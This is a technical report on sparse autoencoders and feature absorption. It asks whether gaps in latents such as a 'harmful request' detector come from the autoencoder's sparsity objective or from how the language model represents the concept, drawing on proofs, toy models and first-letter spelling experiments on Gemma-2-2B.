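# Does feature absorption come from the sparse autoencoder or from how the model represents values?

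## Sparse autoencoders, absorption and two explanations of a gap

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break a language model's internal activity into many separate detectors that a person can examine and name. Researchers use these detectors to look for concepts inside a model, including safety-related ones such as harm or deception, and sometimes to change the model's behaviour. A known defect is that a detector that seems to stand for a general concept often fails to respond to some clear examples of it.

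In a hypothetical case, a detector responds to requests for bomb-making instructions, forged prescriptions and threatening letters. After reading a few dozen of these examples, a researcher labels it "harmful request". A user then asks the model how to poison a neighbour's dog. The detector stays at zero, and a different one, which responds to talk of poisons and toxic doses, activates instead. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) also uses a hypothetical harmful-request detector to make the general point that the examples that activate a detector show what it responds to but not what it misses. Studying the detector can reveal how the model handles harm in general if it responds to every harmful request, but otherwise the researcher learns only about the kinds it covers.

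The model may represent the dog request as harmful in the same way as the others, with the autoencoder including that information in its "poison" feature. Or the model may have no general representation of harm, only several narrower ones, in which case the researcher's label was too broad. Anyone hoping to edit a value in a model needs to know which is true, because a general concept of harm can be edited only if the model has one.

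### Directions in the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are the model's activations there.

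A direction is a vector of length one in the same space as the activations. The dot product a·d measures how far an activation a extends along a direction d. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts as directions, so the further an activation extends along the direction for "this text is in French", the more strongly that concept is present. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) accordingly approximates an activation as a constant vector plus a weighted sum of directions, with most of the weights at zero for any given input.

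Concepts are hard to find in the vector's individual numbers. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but models appear to represent far more than n concepts by letting the directions overlap a little, which researchers call superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the drawback as interference, meaning that a reading along one direction also picks up a bit of every overlapping concept that is active at the same time. This is tolerable as long as few concepts are active at once.

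Researchers have not settled whether models are really composed of such features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Bricken and colleagues raised this question and remained agnostic. The dispute over absorption is a narrower, partly testable version of it.

### How the autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover the directions and their weights without any labels. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, write it as two equations:

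f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first equation is the encoder. W_enc is a matrix with one row for each unit, or latent, of the autoencoder. The encoder computes a score for each latent by taking the dot product of its row with the activation a and adding its bias from b_enc. The function σ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero. A latent fires when its entry in f is above zero. The second equation, the decoder, rebuilds the activation. Each column of W_dec is the decoder vector of one latent. The result â is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its latent's entry in f, plus the bias b_dec. Together, the decoder vectors are called the dictionary. Dictionaries are large. The ones that Tian and colleagues took from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, have from 65,000 to a million latents, with between 20 and 200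 active on an average token.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the following loss small:

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which adds up how strongly all the latents fired, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. Some variants penalise the number of active latents instead of their summed strength. Top-K autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k highest scores. Researchers describe the sparsity of all these variants by L0, the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

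The loss rewards rebuilding activations accurately from few latents. It has no term for meaning or for what the model later does with the activation, so an autoencoder can achieve a low loss even if none of its latents matches a concept. Each latent also has two separate parts, an encoder row that determines when it fires and a decoder vector that determines what it adds to the reconstruction, and nothing forces the two to represent the same concept.

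### Parents, children and gaps

Some concepts imply others. Every request for help with poisoning someone is a harmful request, and the word "short" starts with S. In each pair, the general concept is the parent and the specific one is the child.

A latent's gap is the set of cases where its apparent meaning suggests it should fire but it doesn't. Chanin and colleagues introduced the term "feature absorption" for a parent latent that has a gap because a child latent fires in those cases and supplies the parent's direction too. The parent's encoder row has come to exclude the child's cases, and the child's decoder vector has taken on a share of the parent's direction, so the autoencoder can still reconstruct the activation perfectly. In the invented case, the "poison" latent would add some "harmful" along with "poison", leaving the "harmful request" latent nothing to contribute. Chanin and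 colleagues prove that the sparsity penalty favours this arrangement under stated assumptions, and they traced a real instance in which a "starts with S" latent did not fire on "short".

Feature splitting divides a general latent into specific ones that together still cover it. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), separate latents for commas, periods and question marks replace a "punctuation" latent. In absorption, the general latent remains and its label still looks right, but it fails to activate on some of the inputs the label describes.

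Holes of that kind are hard to predict. A forum post, *looking for feature absorption automatically*, gives the hypothetical example of a "deceptive behavior" latent that tracks deception on every day except Monday. Anyone can check a spelling latent against how words are spelled. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* points out that the problem is worse for concepts like deception, which may have no true labels to check against. Harm falls between the two, because people can label harmful requests but don't always agree.

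*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and Jiao, 2026) uses "absorption" for the case in which a parent (fruit) and its children (apple, banana and pear) collapse into one shared direction. This report uses the word in close to the reverse sense, where the child latent survives and takes over some of the parent latent's cases.

Not every gap comes from absorption, either. Tian and colleagues treat absorption as one special cause of poor sensitivity, their term for a latent's failure to fire on texts like the ones that activate it. In a Top-K autoencoder, a latent can have a positive score and still end at zero because k other latents scored higher. A latent's label can also be wrong from the start. Calling a gap "absorption" goes beyond observing it, because the term assumes that there was a parent direction for the child latent to carry.

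### The dictionary explanation, the model explanation and a mixed case

The dictionary explanation makes two claims about a gap. The first is that the model represents the general concept along one direction, and that activations in the gap extend along it just as the others do. The second is that the SAE's training objective produced the gap, because folding that direction into the decoder vectors of specific latents gives a lower loss than having the general latent fire every time. On this view, the general latent doesn't fire on the dog because of how the SAE divides the concept among its latents, and a tool with a different objective might not show the gap.

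If the model explanation is right, the first claim is false. The model has many specific concepts, such as poisoning, fraud and harassment, or concepts that group the cases in unfamiliar ways, but no single general concept of harm. The latent labeled "harmful request" then represents one of these concepts fairly accurately. It has a gap only because a person saw that its strongest examples were all harmful and gave it a label that covers more than the latent does.

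Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, faced this ambiguity when SAE latents did worse than a simpler classifier at detecting harmful intent. They suggest that the model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE is working as intended and the classifier is combining many concepts. Alternatively, the model may have the concept and the SAE may be bad at learning it. They add that harmful intent may itself be a fuzzy idea that depends on the values of whoever writes the labels.

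There may also be a mixed case, in which the model has a general concept whose boundaries differ from those of the human label. Suppose that one direction represents anything likely to get somebody physically hurt. It would include a question about climbing without ropes and exclude tax fraud. A latent that followed this direction perfectly would still seem to have a gap at tax fraud and a false alarm at climbing. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) formalize this possibility in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They define a concept as a set of examples and observe that a model's sets need not match people's. A gap is then a mismatch between two sets, and we need further evidence to tell which of them, if either, is at fault.

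The accounts disagree about what the residual stream contains at the request that the latent missed. Under the dictionary explanation, the activation for the dog request has a component along a shared harm direction, and the "poison" latent's decoder vector supplies that component in the reconstruction. Under the model explanation, the model has a poison direction but no shared harm direction. In the mixed case, a shared direction exists, but the activation for a missed request has no component along it because the request falls outside the model's boundary for harm. Different gaps could well have different causes, even in the same latent.

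### Probes and interventions

To find out what an activation contains, researchers need a method that doesn't rely on the SAE. They use dense directions, which they compute from the raw residual stream with labelled examples.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a label from activations. It computes a score w·a + b and predicts "harmful" when the score is above zero. Training, usually by logistic regression, finds the weights w and bias b that best separate the labelled examples. The vector w, scaled to length one, is a dense direction. A k-sparse probe works the same way but takes only k of an SAE's latents as input. To choose them, Chanin and colleagues first fit a probe with a penalty on its weights, then keep the k latents with the largest weights. If one latent is enough to predict the label, the SAE has isolated it. Both kinds of probe can rely on accidental patterns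 in the data. For example, if all the harmful examples are longer than the harmless ones, a probe can use length to predict the label.

Difference in means is a simpler way to get a dense direction. It subtracts the average activation over harmless prompts from the average over harmful prompts and scales the result to length one. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) do this in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* with as few as 32 prompts of each kind, always reading the activation at the same position in the text. The method involves no fitting, so the direction includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, wanted or not.

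Ablation removes something from the activations to see what changes in the output. Ablating a direction r subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it, giving x′ = x − (x·r) r. Ablating a latent means encoding the activation, setting that latent to zero and decoding again. Chanin and colleagues also add back the SAE's reconstruction error, so that a flaw in the reconstruction isn't mistaken for an effect of the latent. The two kinds of ablation have different effects in a gap. The latent is already zero there, so ablating it changes nothing, even if the direction it is supposed to represent is present and the model depends on it.

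Steering adds a direction instead of removing one: x′ = x + αr, where α sets the strength. If adding a "harm" direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse it, then later layers respond to that direction. This doesn't show that the model relies on the direction without steering, which ablation comes closer to testing. Joad and colleagues say they use both interventions to test whether a direction is relevant to refusal, not to establish that it mediates refusal.

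### Three tests of a unified concept

For a model to have a unified concept of harm, one direction must pass three separate tests.

The reading test measures whether a probe can read the concept from the activations. The probe is trained on some harmful and harmless requests, then classifies new requests of the same kinds.

The transfer test uses a kind of request that was not in the probe's training data. For example, the probe might be trained on requests about fraud, harassment and weapons, then tested on requests about poisoning.

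The use test checks whether the model uses the direction in its own computation. If it does, ablating the direction or steering along it should change the model's behaviour for every kind of harm. Probing cannot replace this test because, as Chanin and colleagues note, a probe may extract information that the model never uses. Shi and colleagues make the same distinction in a six-level scale for claims about a feature, where a successful probe supports a claim near the bottom and a claim near the top needs an intervention with a measured change in behaviour.

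| | Reading test | Transfer test | Use test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dictionary explanation** | Passes, including on requests inside the latent's gap | Passes on kinds of harm that were absent from training | Passes: one direction changes behaviour for every kind |
| **Model explanation** | May pass, because a probe can add many specific directions together | Fails, or passes only for kinds that resemble the training ones | Fails: one direction changes behaviour for some kinds and leaves others alone |
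| **Mixed case** | Passes for most requests, with errors where the model's border departs from the label | Passes for unseen kinds inside the model's border | Passes inside the model's border, so an edit misses some harmful requests and affects some harmless ones |

The reading test does little to separate the explanations. If a model has separate directions for poisoning, fraud and threats, a probe can set w to roughly their sum, and the score will be high whenever any of them is present. The probe would look like a harm detector even if the model had no general concept of harm.

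Transfer is stronger evidence, especially when the kinds are very different. A probe trained on murder requests may succeed on the dog example because both involve killing, and a direction specific to killing would be enough for that. It would be harder to explain success on tax fraud with such a specific direction.

The use test has its own limitation when the behaviour is refusal. Many separate judgements could feed into a single late signal that makes the model decline, and a direction for that signal would control every kind of refusal without representing the concept of harm. The token position at which the activation is read therefore matters. Joad and colleagues read it at the last token before the model's reply, and they acknowledge that this captures the model's commitment to a response more than its earlier processing of the request.

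## Proofs and toy models in which the general concept is known to exist

Researchers can't directly check whether a language model has a general concept of harm. In a toy model, they know the general concept exists because they write it into the data. If an autoencoder trained on that data still has a general latent that fails to activate on some examples of the concept, the failure must come from the autoencoder.

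### The proof, step by step

Chanin and colleagues start with a parent feature f1 and a child feature f2, which are perpendicular unit vectors. The child never appears without the parent. For example, f1 could be "starts with S" and f2 could be "short". An activation h is the sum of whichever features are present, so there are three possible inputs: f1 alone (with probability p10), f1 + f2 (p11), and the zero vector (p00).

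Two latents handle these features. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent the child latent has absorbed:

- The parent latent has encoder f1 − δf2 and decoder f1.
- The child latent has encoder f2 and decoder f2 + δf1.

At δ = 0, each latent represents one feature. At δ = 1, when the child feature is present, it completely cancels the parent latent's score, and the child latent's decoder supplies the whole parent direction.

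When only the parent is present, the parent latent's score is (f1 − δf2)·f1 = 1, the child latent's score is 0, and the output is f1. When both are present, the parent latent's score is (f1 − δf2)·(f1 + f2) = 1 − δ, the child latent's score is 1, and the output is (1 − δ)f1 + (f2 + δf1) = f1 + f2. The δ terms cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect in both cases at every value of δ, and only the sparsity penalty can make one value of δ better than another.

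The toy experiment that accompanies the proof has the parent present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%. With those rates, the latents fire as follows:

| Input | Probability | Parent latent | Child latent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 alone | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f1 + f2 | 0.05 | 1 − δ | 1 | 2 − δ |
| Neither | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected sparsity penalty on these two features is p11(2 − δ) + p10. It falls steadily as δ rises, from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption, a one-sixth reduction with no loss of accuracy.

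The penalty keeps falling as δ rises from 0 to 1 even if every decoder vector is held at length one. Training setups often impose this constraint because an autoencoder can otherwise lower the penalty by doubling a decoder vector and halving the activation that multiplies it. The constraint matters here because the child latent's decoder would otherwise get longer as δ grows. With its decoder held at length one, the child latent must fire at √(1 + δ²) instead of 1 when both features are present, and the penalty becomes p11(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p10. At δ = 1 that is 0.05 × 1.414 + 0.20, or about 0.271. The reduction from δ = 0 is about 0.029, compared with 0.05 without the constraint.

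No other perfect reconstruction with unit-length decoders has a smaller sum of weights. The vector f1 + f2 has length √2, so by the triangle inequality, unit vectors that add up to it need weights summing to at least √2. A single latent pointing along f1 + f2 reaches that minimum, whereas separate latents for parent and child have weights summing to 2. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a matching theorem from a research agenda by Lionel Levine. For two nested features and an idealised objective that chooses the best weights for each input directly, the optimal dictionary has one vector on the parent and one on the joint direction.

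If the penalty is on the number of active latents, only full absorption lowers it, because two latents are active at any δ below 1 and full absorption leaves one.

Geometry doesn't force the gap either. A latent with encoder f1 would fire on every parent case and on nothing else. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang and colleagues prove when such a latent can exist. A single ReLU latent can separate a concept's cases from all others exactly when the smallest convex region around the concept's cases doesn't touch the smallest convex region around the rest, even at the boundary. Otherwise, any single latent will miss some of the concept's cases or fire on cases outside it, whatever the sparsity penalty. So will a linear probe, since it also draws one flat boundary. Such a gap would be evidence against the model representing the concept with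 a single direction. The parent concept in the proof meets the condition, so a latent without the gap is available, but it incurs a larger sparsity penalty.

### Four features in fifty dimensions

Chanin and colleagues note that the proof compares settings within one family of encoders and decoders. It doesn't show which of those settings training will reach. To test this, they trained autoencoders on artificial data with four features, each represented by a random direction in a 50-dimensional space, with all four directions at right angles to each other. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. The autoencoder had four latents, one for each feature.

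When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. The experimenters then made feature 1 appear only when feature 0 was also present and changed nothing else, keeping feature 1's overall rate at 5%. The latent for feature 0 kept a perfect decoder but stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder for feature 1 became a mixture of both features. The autoencoder still recovered the two features that remained independent perfectly.

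This is a clean demonstration because only the co-occurrence differed between the two runs. In both, the parent's direction was in the data at full strength, even when its latent did not activate.

Real features probably vary in strength, so Chanin and colleagues also let the parent's magnitude vary a little around 1, which produced what they call partial absorption. With both features at strength 1.0, the child latent fired at 1.27 and the parent latent at 0.22. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.90, the parent latent fell to 0.12, and at 0.75 it did not fire. These numbers fit the unit-length version of the proof with δ at about 0.78. The child latent should then fire at √(1 + 0.78²) ≈ 1.27, and the parent latent at the parent's strength minus 0.78, or zero if that is negative.

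This happens because the child latent carries a fixed amount of the parent feature and can't adjust it. When the parent feature is strong, the parent latent fires weakly to make up the difference. Otherwise it doesn't fire. If the same thing happened with harm, the "harmful request" latent might fire weakly on a blatant poisoning request and not at all on a milder one. A researcher who looked only at blatant cases would underestimate how much the latent misses.

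In another variant, feature 1 appeared without its parent 5% of the time. Absorption weakened but didn't disappear. With both features present, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1, which corresponds to a δ of roughly 0.33. Absorption now causes reconstruction error, because the child latent adds some of the parent even when the parent is absent. In the proof's original setup, this error is δ² each time. When it is included, δ = λp11/(2p01), up to a maximum of 1, minimizes the loss, where p01 is the probability of the child appearing alone. So absorption should grow with the sparsity penalty and shrink as the child appears alone more often.

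This matters for applying the result to values. The word "short" always starts with S, but talk of poisons is often harmless, as in a toxicology lecture or a detective novel. If "poison" is the child latent, the hierarchy is leaky, and the toy model would predict weaker absorption than in spelling. But this extrapolates from a four-feature model, and I wouldn't put much weight on it without measurements.

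### Trained autoencoders and the cheapest solution

*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the best solution recovers the true features and absorption is a sign that training got stuck at a worse one. The paper assumes that activations are sparse sums of true feature directions that overlap by at most a small amount ε. An autoencoder whose encoder and decoder copy those directions then has an error of order ε², which is close to the best possible.

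Tang and colleagues' example has two features and two latents, and only the higher-scoring latent may fire. If one latent happens to score higher on both features, the other never fires. The winning latent's decoder settles on a weighted average of the two features. Small adjustments can't improve on this, so gradient descent stays there even though a better solution exists. Tang and colleagues use "absorption" for any latent that responds to two or more features, which is broader than a parent latent failing to fire on some inputs that contain its feature.

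The two theories conflict less than they seem to because they make different assumptions. Tang and colleagues characterise the best solution in the limit where features are so rare that an input almost never contains two of them. Nested features violate this assumption because the parent is present whenever the child is. The basic loss Tang and colleagues use also has no sparsity penalty, since the activation function enforces sparsity instead. The proof by Chanin and colleagues does cover nested features under a sparsity penalty. Better optimisation would help an autoencoder stuck at a poor solution, but the proof implies that it would push one with nested features further into absorption.

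Plascencia found a setting where training doesn't reach the theoretical optimum. The data had 256 features packed into 64 dimensions, with about eight active at a time. Plascencia sorted the features into 128 pairs and varied the share of pairs that were nested, the sparsity penalty and the size of the dictionary. Across 200 training runs under a fixed protocol, and 3,300 more with a faster optimiser, no autoencoder recovered all the features. By the study's criterion, none merged a parent with its child either, even when every pair was nested.

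Training instead produced a "diffuse phase", in which reconstruction was nearly perfect but the latents mostly pointed between the true features. In the 200 protocol runs, the average median cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching latent ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across settings, below the 0.95 needed to count as a match. The share of latents active at once was 10 to 28 times the share of features present. Doubling the training time in one setting raised the median similarity from 0.727 to 0.729.

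In such a regime, the autoencoder could cause gaps in a latent without any absorption, because the latent never matched a concept. Large published autoencoders are probably not in this regime. Between 23% and 48% of Plascencia's latents were active at once, while the Gemma Scope autoencoder in which Chanin and colleagues found the gap at "short" activates an average of 59 latents out of about 16,000. The nested children were also much rarer than other features, so the experiment can't separate the effects of nesting and rarity. Still, it's a good reason not to assume that a trained autoencoder contains the solution with the lowest loss in theory.

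### When the children disappear instead

*HiPACE*, by Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the geometric account), also derives a threshold for what it calls absorption. The threshold marks when a single latent for the parent will replace separate latents for the children, which is nearly the reverse of a gap in the parent.

Each child in their model has the direction v + αr, where v is the parent direction that all the children share, r is the child's own direction, and α sets how distinctive the child is. Suppose k children are present at once. With one latent per child, the reconstruction is perfect and the penalty is λk. A single latent for v costs only λ, but it loses every child's distinctive part, for an error of α²k. The single latent is at least as cheap when

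λ ≥ λ_c = α²k/(k − 1).

With α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.50 for two children and 0.33 for four, and it approaches 0.25 as more are added. With only one child present, using the parent latent is never better, because it doesn't reduce the penalty and still introduces an error. So the argument depends on several siblings appearing in the same activation. This is easy to arrange in artificial data but may not be common in text, where a token is usually about an apple or a pear and not both.

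A parent latent above this threshold fires for every child, so it has no gap. *HiPACE* states in its appendix that the theorem does not predict the skipped cases that Chanin and colleagues measured.

The predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 synthetic settings, but this check mostly confirms the algebra because it compared the losses of the two strategies sample by sample. Training autoencoders on the synthetic data was a stronger test, and they matched the prediction to within one step of the sparsity budget in 12 of 16 settings.

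Zhang and colleagues then tested the theory on Pythia-160m, a small open language model, using families of words from WordNet, a database of English word relations. They measured parent dominance, which is how much more closely the decoders matched a family's parent direction than its child directions. The theory predicts less parent dominance in families with a higher estimated threshold. On families held back for testing, the correlation between the two was −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, and randomly assembled families didn't show the same pattern. However, their preregistered measure had given a correlation of +0.41, when they needed −0.6 or lower. They traced the failure to family size and then developed the new measure before running the held-out test.

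They also steered the model. Adding the parent direction raised the model's preference for the parent category by a median of 0.0523, and adding a child direction raised it by the same amount. This shows that the family's directions affect the output, but not whether the model uses a parent concept separately from its children.

In this setup, when α² = 0.25, any two children's directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. We can describe their shared part v as a general concept, or we can say the model has several specific concepts whose directions overlap. The activations are the same under both descriptions, so any difference would lie in what later layers do with v.

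### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) mainly complains that autoencoders and similar methods may find features of the activations instead of features of the model. Features of the activations are whatever helps describe the activations' statistical pattern, while features of the model are the variables its own computations use. An autoencoder trained on one layer's activations learns only from that pattern, so it may well miss the variables the model uses.

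In Chughtai and Bushnaq's clearest example, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. The model's features are therefore blue, red, square and circle. An autoencoder with four latents could learn these features, but two latents would fire for every object. If it instead learned one latent for each combination, such as "blue square", only one would fire. The combinations therefore score better on the sparsity objective, and Chughtai and Bushnaq doubt that adjusting the penalty would help.

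Blue and square aren't parent and child, since blue things needn't be square. Yet the "blue" latent disappears entirely instead of just having a gap. The same effect with harm would produce a dictionary with latents for harmful chemistry questions and harmful legal questions but none for harm itself, even though the model's later layers read harm as one variable. So even a dictionary with only specific latents wouldn't show that the cause is how the model represents harm.

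The opposite error can also occur, where the dictionary contains a specific feature that the model lacks. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, shows this with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. The layer in this example computes the absolute value of each number in its input. It can do this with two simple units per number, one for positive values and one for negative, and a transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly those units.

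Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, recur in 5% of the training data. The transcoder acquired a latent that detected this input and produced the whole output by itself. The three general latents that should have handled the input rotated so that they no longer fired on it. The absolute value function does not treat that input specially, so the transcoder had memorised something that the layer had not. Such latents need both repetition in the data and pressure towards sparsity, because activating one latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating three.

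The pattern in Olah's example looks just like absorption, because general latents don't fire when a specific one does, but the specific latent is an artefact, whereas the child in the proof by Chanin and colleagues is a real feature. A "poison" latent that fires where a "harmful request" latent fails to might therefore reflect a concept in the model, or only a kind of text that was common in the autoencoder's training data. Olah removed the memorised latent by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. This requires information about the layer's computation that activations alone don't provide. Olah asks readers to treat the note's claims with low confidence, and the example concerns a transcoder that replaces a layer, where a wrong mechanism matters more than it does in an autoencoder that only describes activations.

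*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that scores measuring how well a generated explanation of a latent agrees with its activations fail to separate trained models from random ones. A latent that looks meaningful can therefore reflect structure in the text and be poor evidence of what the model has learned.

### The parent is an assumption

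All of these results start from a list of true features or a known function, and the proof by Chanin and colleagues assumes f1. The proof does undercut the inference that a gap in when a latent activates means the model lacks the concept. Even in a model with a fully general concept of harm, we should expect gaps like a "harmful request" latent not activating on the dog-poisoning request.

These proofs and toy models don't show that a gap in a latent's firing implies the model has the general concept, because a model without the concept can produce the same gap. For example, a model could have one direction shared by weapons, forgery and threats, and a separate, perpendicular direction for poisoning. Even if an autoencoder recovered both directions perfectly, the latent for the shared direction wouldn't fire on a request about poisoning a dog. Observing the gap should therefore barely change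 anyone's view about which kind of model they have.

The decoders are better evidence. Under full absorption with unit-length decoders, the "poison" decoder includes the parent direction, so its cosine similarity with the "harmful request" decoder is about 0.71. In the imagined model without a parent, the similarity is zero. But as the children in *HiPACE* show, overlap alone doesn't establish that the model has a parent concept, because specific concepts can share part of their directions whether or not the model uses that part as a concept of its own.

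## Spelling experiments on real language models

Spelling is a good test case for absorption in a real language model. If a "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short", a vague label can't be the reason. The nesting that the toy models assumed also holds by definition, because the word "short" always starts with S.

A language model receives each token as a single unit, without its individual letters, so it has to learn in training that the token "short" starts with S. Chanin and colleagues checked that Gemma-2-2B, the small Google model they studied, had learned first letters. It named them accurately for tokens of every length, but its accuracy at spelling whole tokens fell as the tokens got longer.

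### The first-letter task

The prompt is a short list of lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T", ending with an incomplete line such as "dog has the first letter:". Chanin and colleagues read the residual stream at the token "dog" itself. They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on 80% of the tokens and tested both the probes and the SAEs on the other 20%.

For each letter, they also picked the SAE latent whose encoder row had the highest cosine similarity with the letter's probe. One or two candidates usually stood out clearly, and picking the latent with a 1-sparse probe gave nearly the same results. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with many levels of sparsity.

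They scored latents and probes by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tokens a latent fires on that start with the letter. Recall is the share of the letter's tokens that the latent fires on, so a gap lowers recall. No SAE matched the probes' F1. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in the sparser SAEs, and the reverse in the denser ones.

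The probe uses the same activations as the SAE, so when the probe classifies a token correctly and the latent doesn't fire, the activations did contain information about the first letter. The latent's low recall alone still doesn't show absorption.

### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues traced one such miss in an SAE for layer 3. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In a prompt containing a series of S words, it fired on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fired there instead.

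The decoder vector of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth that of latent 6510. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the words it detects, so it added about as much of the S direction to "short" as latent 6510 adds to those words.

To test whether the model used this, they measured its score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25 letters. Ablating latent 1085 at "short" lowered the difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5.

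Latent 1085 presumably also carries the meaning of "short", and losing that meaning could have caused the drop. To test this, they projected the S probe's direction out of the latent and repeated the ablation. The large effect disappeared, so the model's answer had depended on the S component.

For the word "short", the evidence that absorption comes from the SAE is very clear. The probe learned its direction from other words, since the SAE experiments used only tokens held out from the probe's training (although variants such as "SHORT" may have been in the training set). That direction is present at "short", and the model uses it there. The fact that the latent doesn't activate on "short" is therefore not evidence about whether Gemma represents it as an S word.

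The gap does matter for editing the model through its latents. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma name a wrong letter. They set the latent for the true first letter to zero and set the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual activation. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, the new letter replaced the old one to a substantial degree on average, but the replacement was complete for some tokens and absent for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since ablating a latent has no effect on tokens in its gap, but other faults in the latents could produce it too.

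### Counting cases of absorption

To find out how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate for each letter. They compute it in three steps:

1. Find the letter's main latents. A k-sparse probe starts with one latent and adds another whenever that raises F1 by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary feature splitting out of the count. One layer 0 SAE, for example, has separate latents for words starting with "l" and with "L", and both count as main latents.
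2. Collect the tokens that the full probe classifies correctly and on which every main latent is silent.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on those tokens. A token counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect beats the runner-up by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

absorption rate = cases of absorption / tokens of the letter that the probe classifies correctly

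They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and report that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work as well as 1.0. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma, the absorption rate rose as SAEs became wider and sparser. We would expect the link with sparsity from the proof.

The measure is conservative because it excludes cases where two latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent fires weakly instead of not firing at all. It also stops working after layer 17. By about layer 18, attention has copied the first letter from the word's token to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Ablating a latent at the word's token then has almost no effect on the answer, so the measure would detect no absorption in these later layers even if the latents had the same gaps as in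 earlier ones.

*SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, avoids this problem by replacing ablation with arithmetic. Suppose latent i has activation aᵢ and decoder vector dᵢ, and p is the probe's direction. The latent then contributes aᵢ(dᵢ·p) along p. The score for a token is

absorption score = A / (A + M)

where A is the total contribution of the absorbing latents and M is that of the main latents. This works at any layer and picks up partial absorption, but it no longer shows that the model uses the direction. Nor does a low score make an SAE good in general. When Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the suite's quality measures, he left this one out because its purpose is to diagnose one specific failure.

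The gaps in when latents fire are clearly not limited to spelling. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied a similar measure to ten families of related words in GPT-2, each with 4 to 16 members. They counted only cases where the family's main latents were completely inactive and another latent supplied at least 40% of the family's direction. In existing SAE designs, the average rate was between 18% and 30%, depending on the design and its sparsity. Some averages varied a lot between training runs (one was 25% with a standard deviation of 14 points).

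All of these measures include only tokens that the probe gets right, so they leave out words whose first letter the model barely represents. An absorption rate can therefore measure how often the SAE misses a direction that is present, but not what share of all gaps arises this way.

### Latents as sets of tokens

Zhang and colleagues, who also proposed the geometric account of when a single latent can separate a concept, studied the first-letter task with a different method. They treated a letter as the set of tokens that start with it and a latent as the set of tokens on which it fires, then counted the overlaps across 168,964 tokens and 36 SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Half the SAEs were ReLU and half Top-K, with between 4,000 and 65,000 latents and six levels of sparsity for each size.

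The latent chosen to represent each letter was the one that fired on the fewest tokens while still firing on at least 70% of the letter's training tokens. At least 70% of that latent's tokens started with the letter in only 5% of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter. In 55% of them, the latent fired on almost all of the letter's tokens, but it fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter had. The latent for B, for instance, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Choosing the latent with the best F1 instead left the 5% figure unchanged.

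Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second place. The letter latents fired on 25% to 90% of tokens with the letter in second place but not first, compared with 3% to 27% of tokens with it in neither place. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these latents represent something like "the letter near the start". They chose this description after seeing their first results, and it's only a rough fit. None of the simple rules they tried, including "the letter is among the first two", predicted the tokens a latent fired on with an F1 above 0.65.

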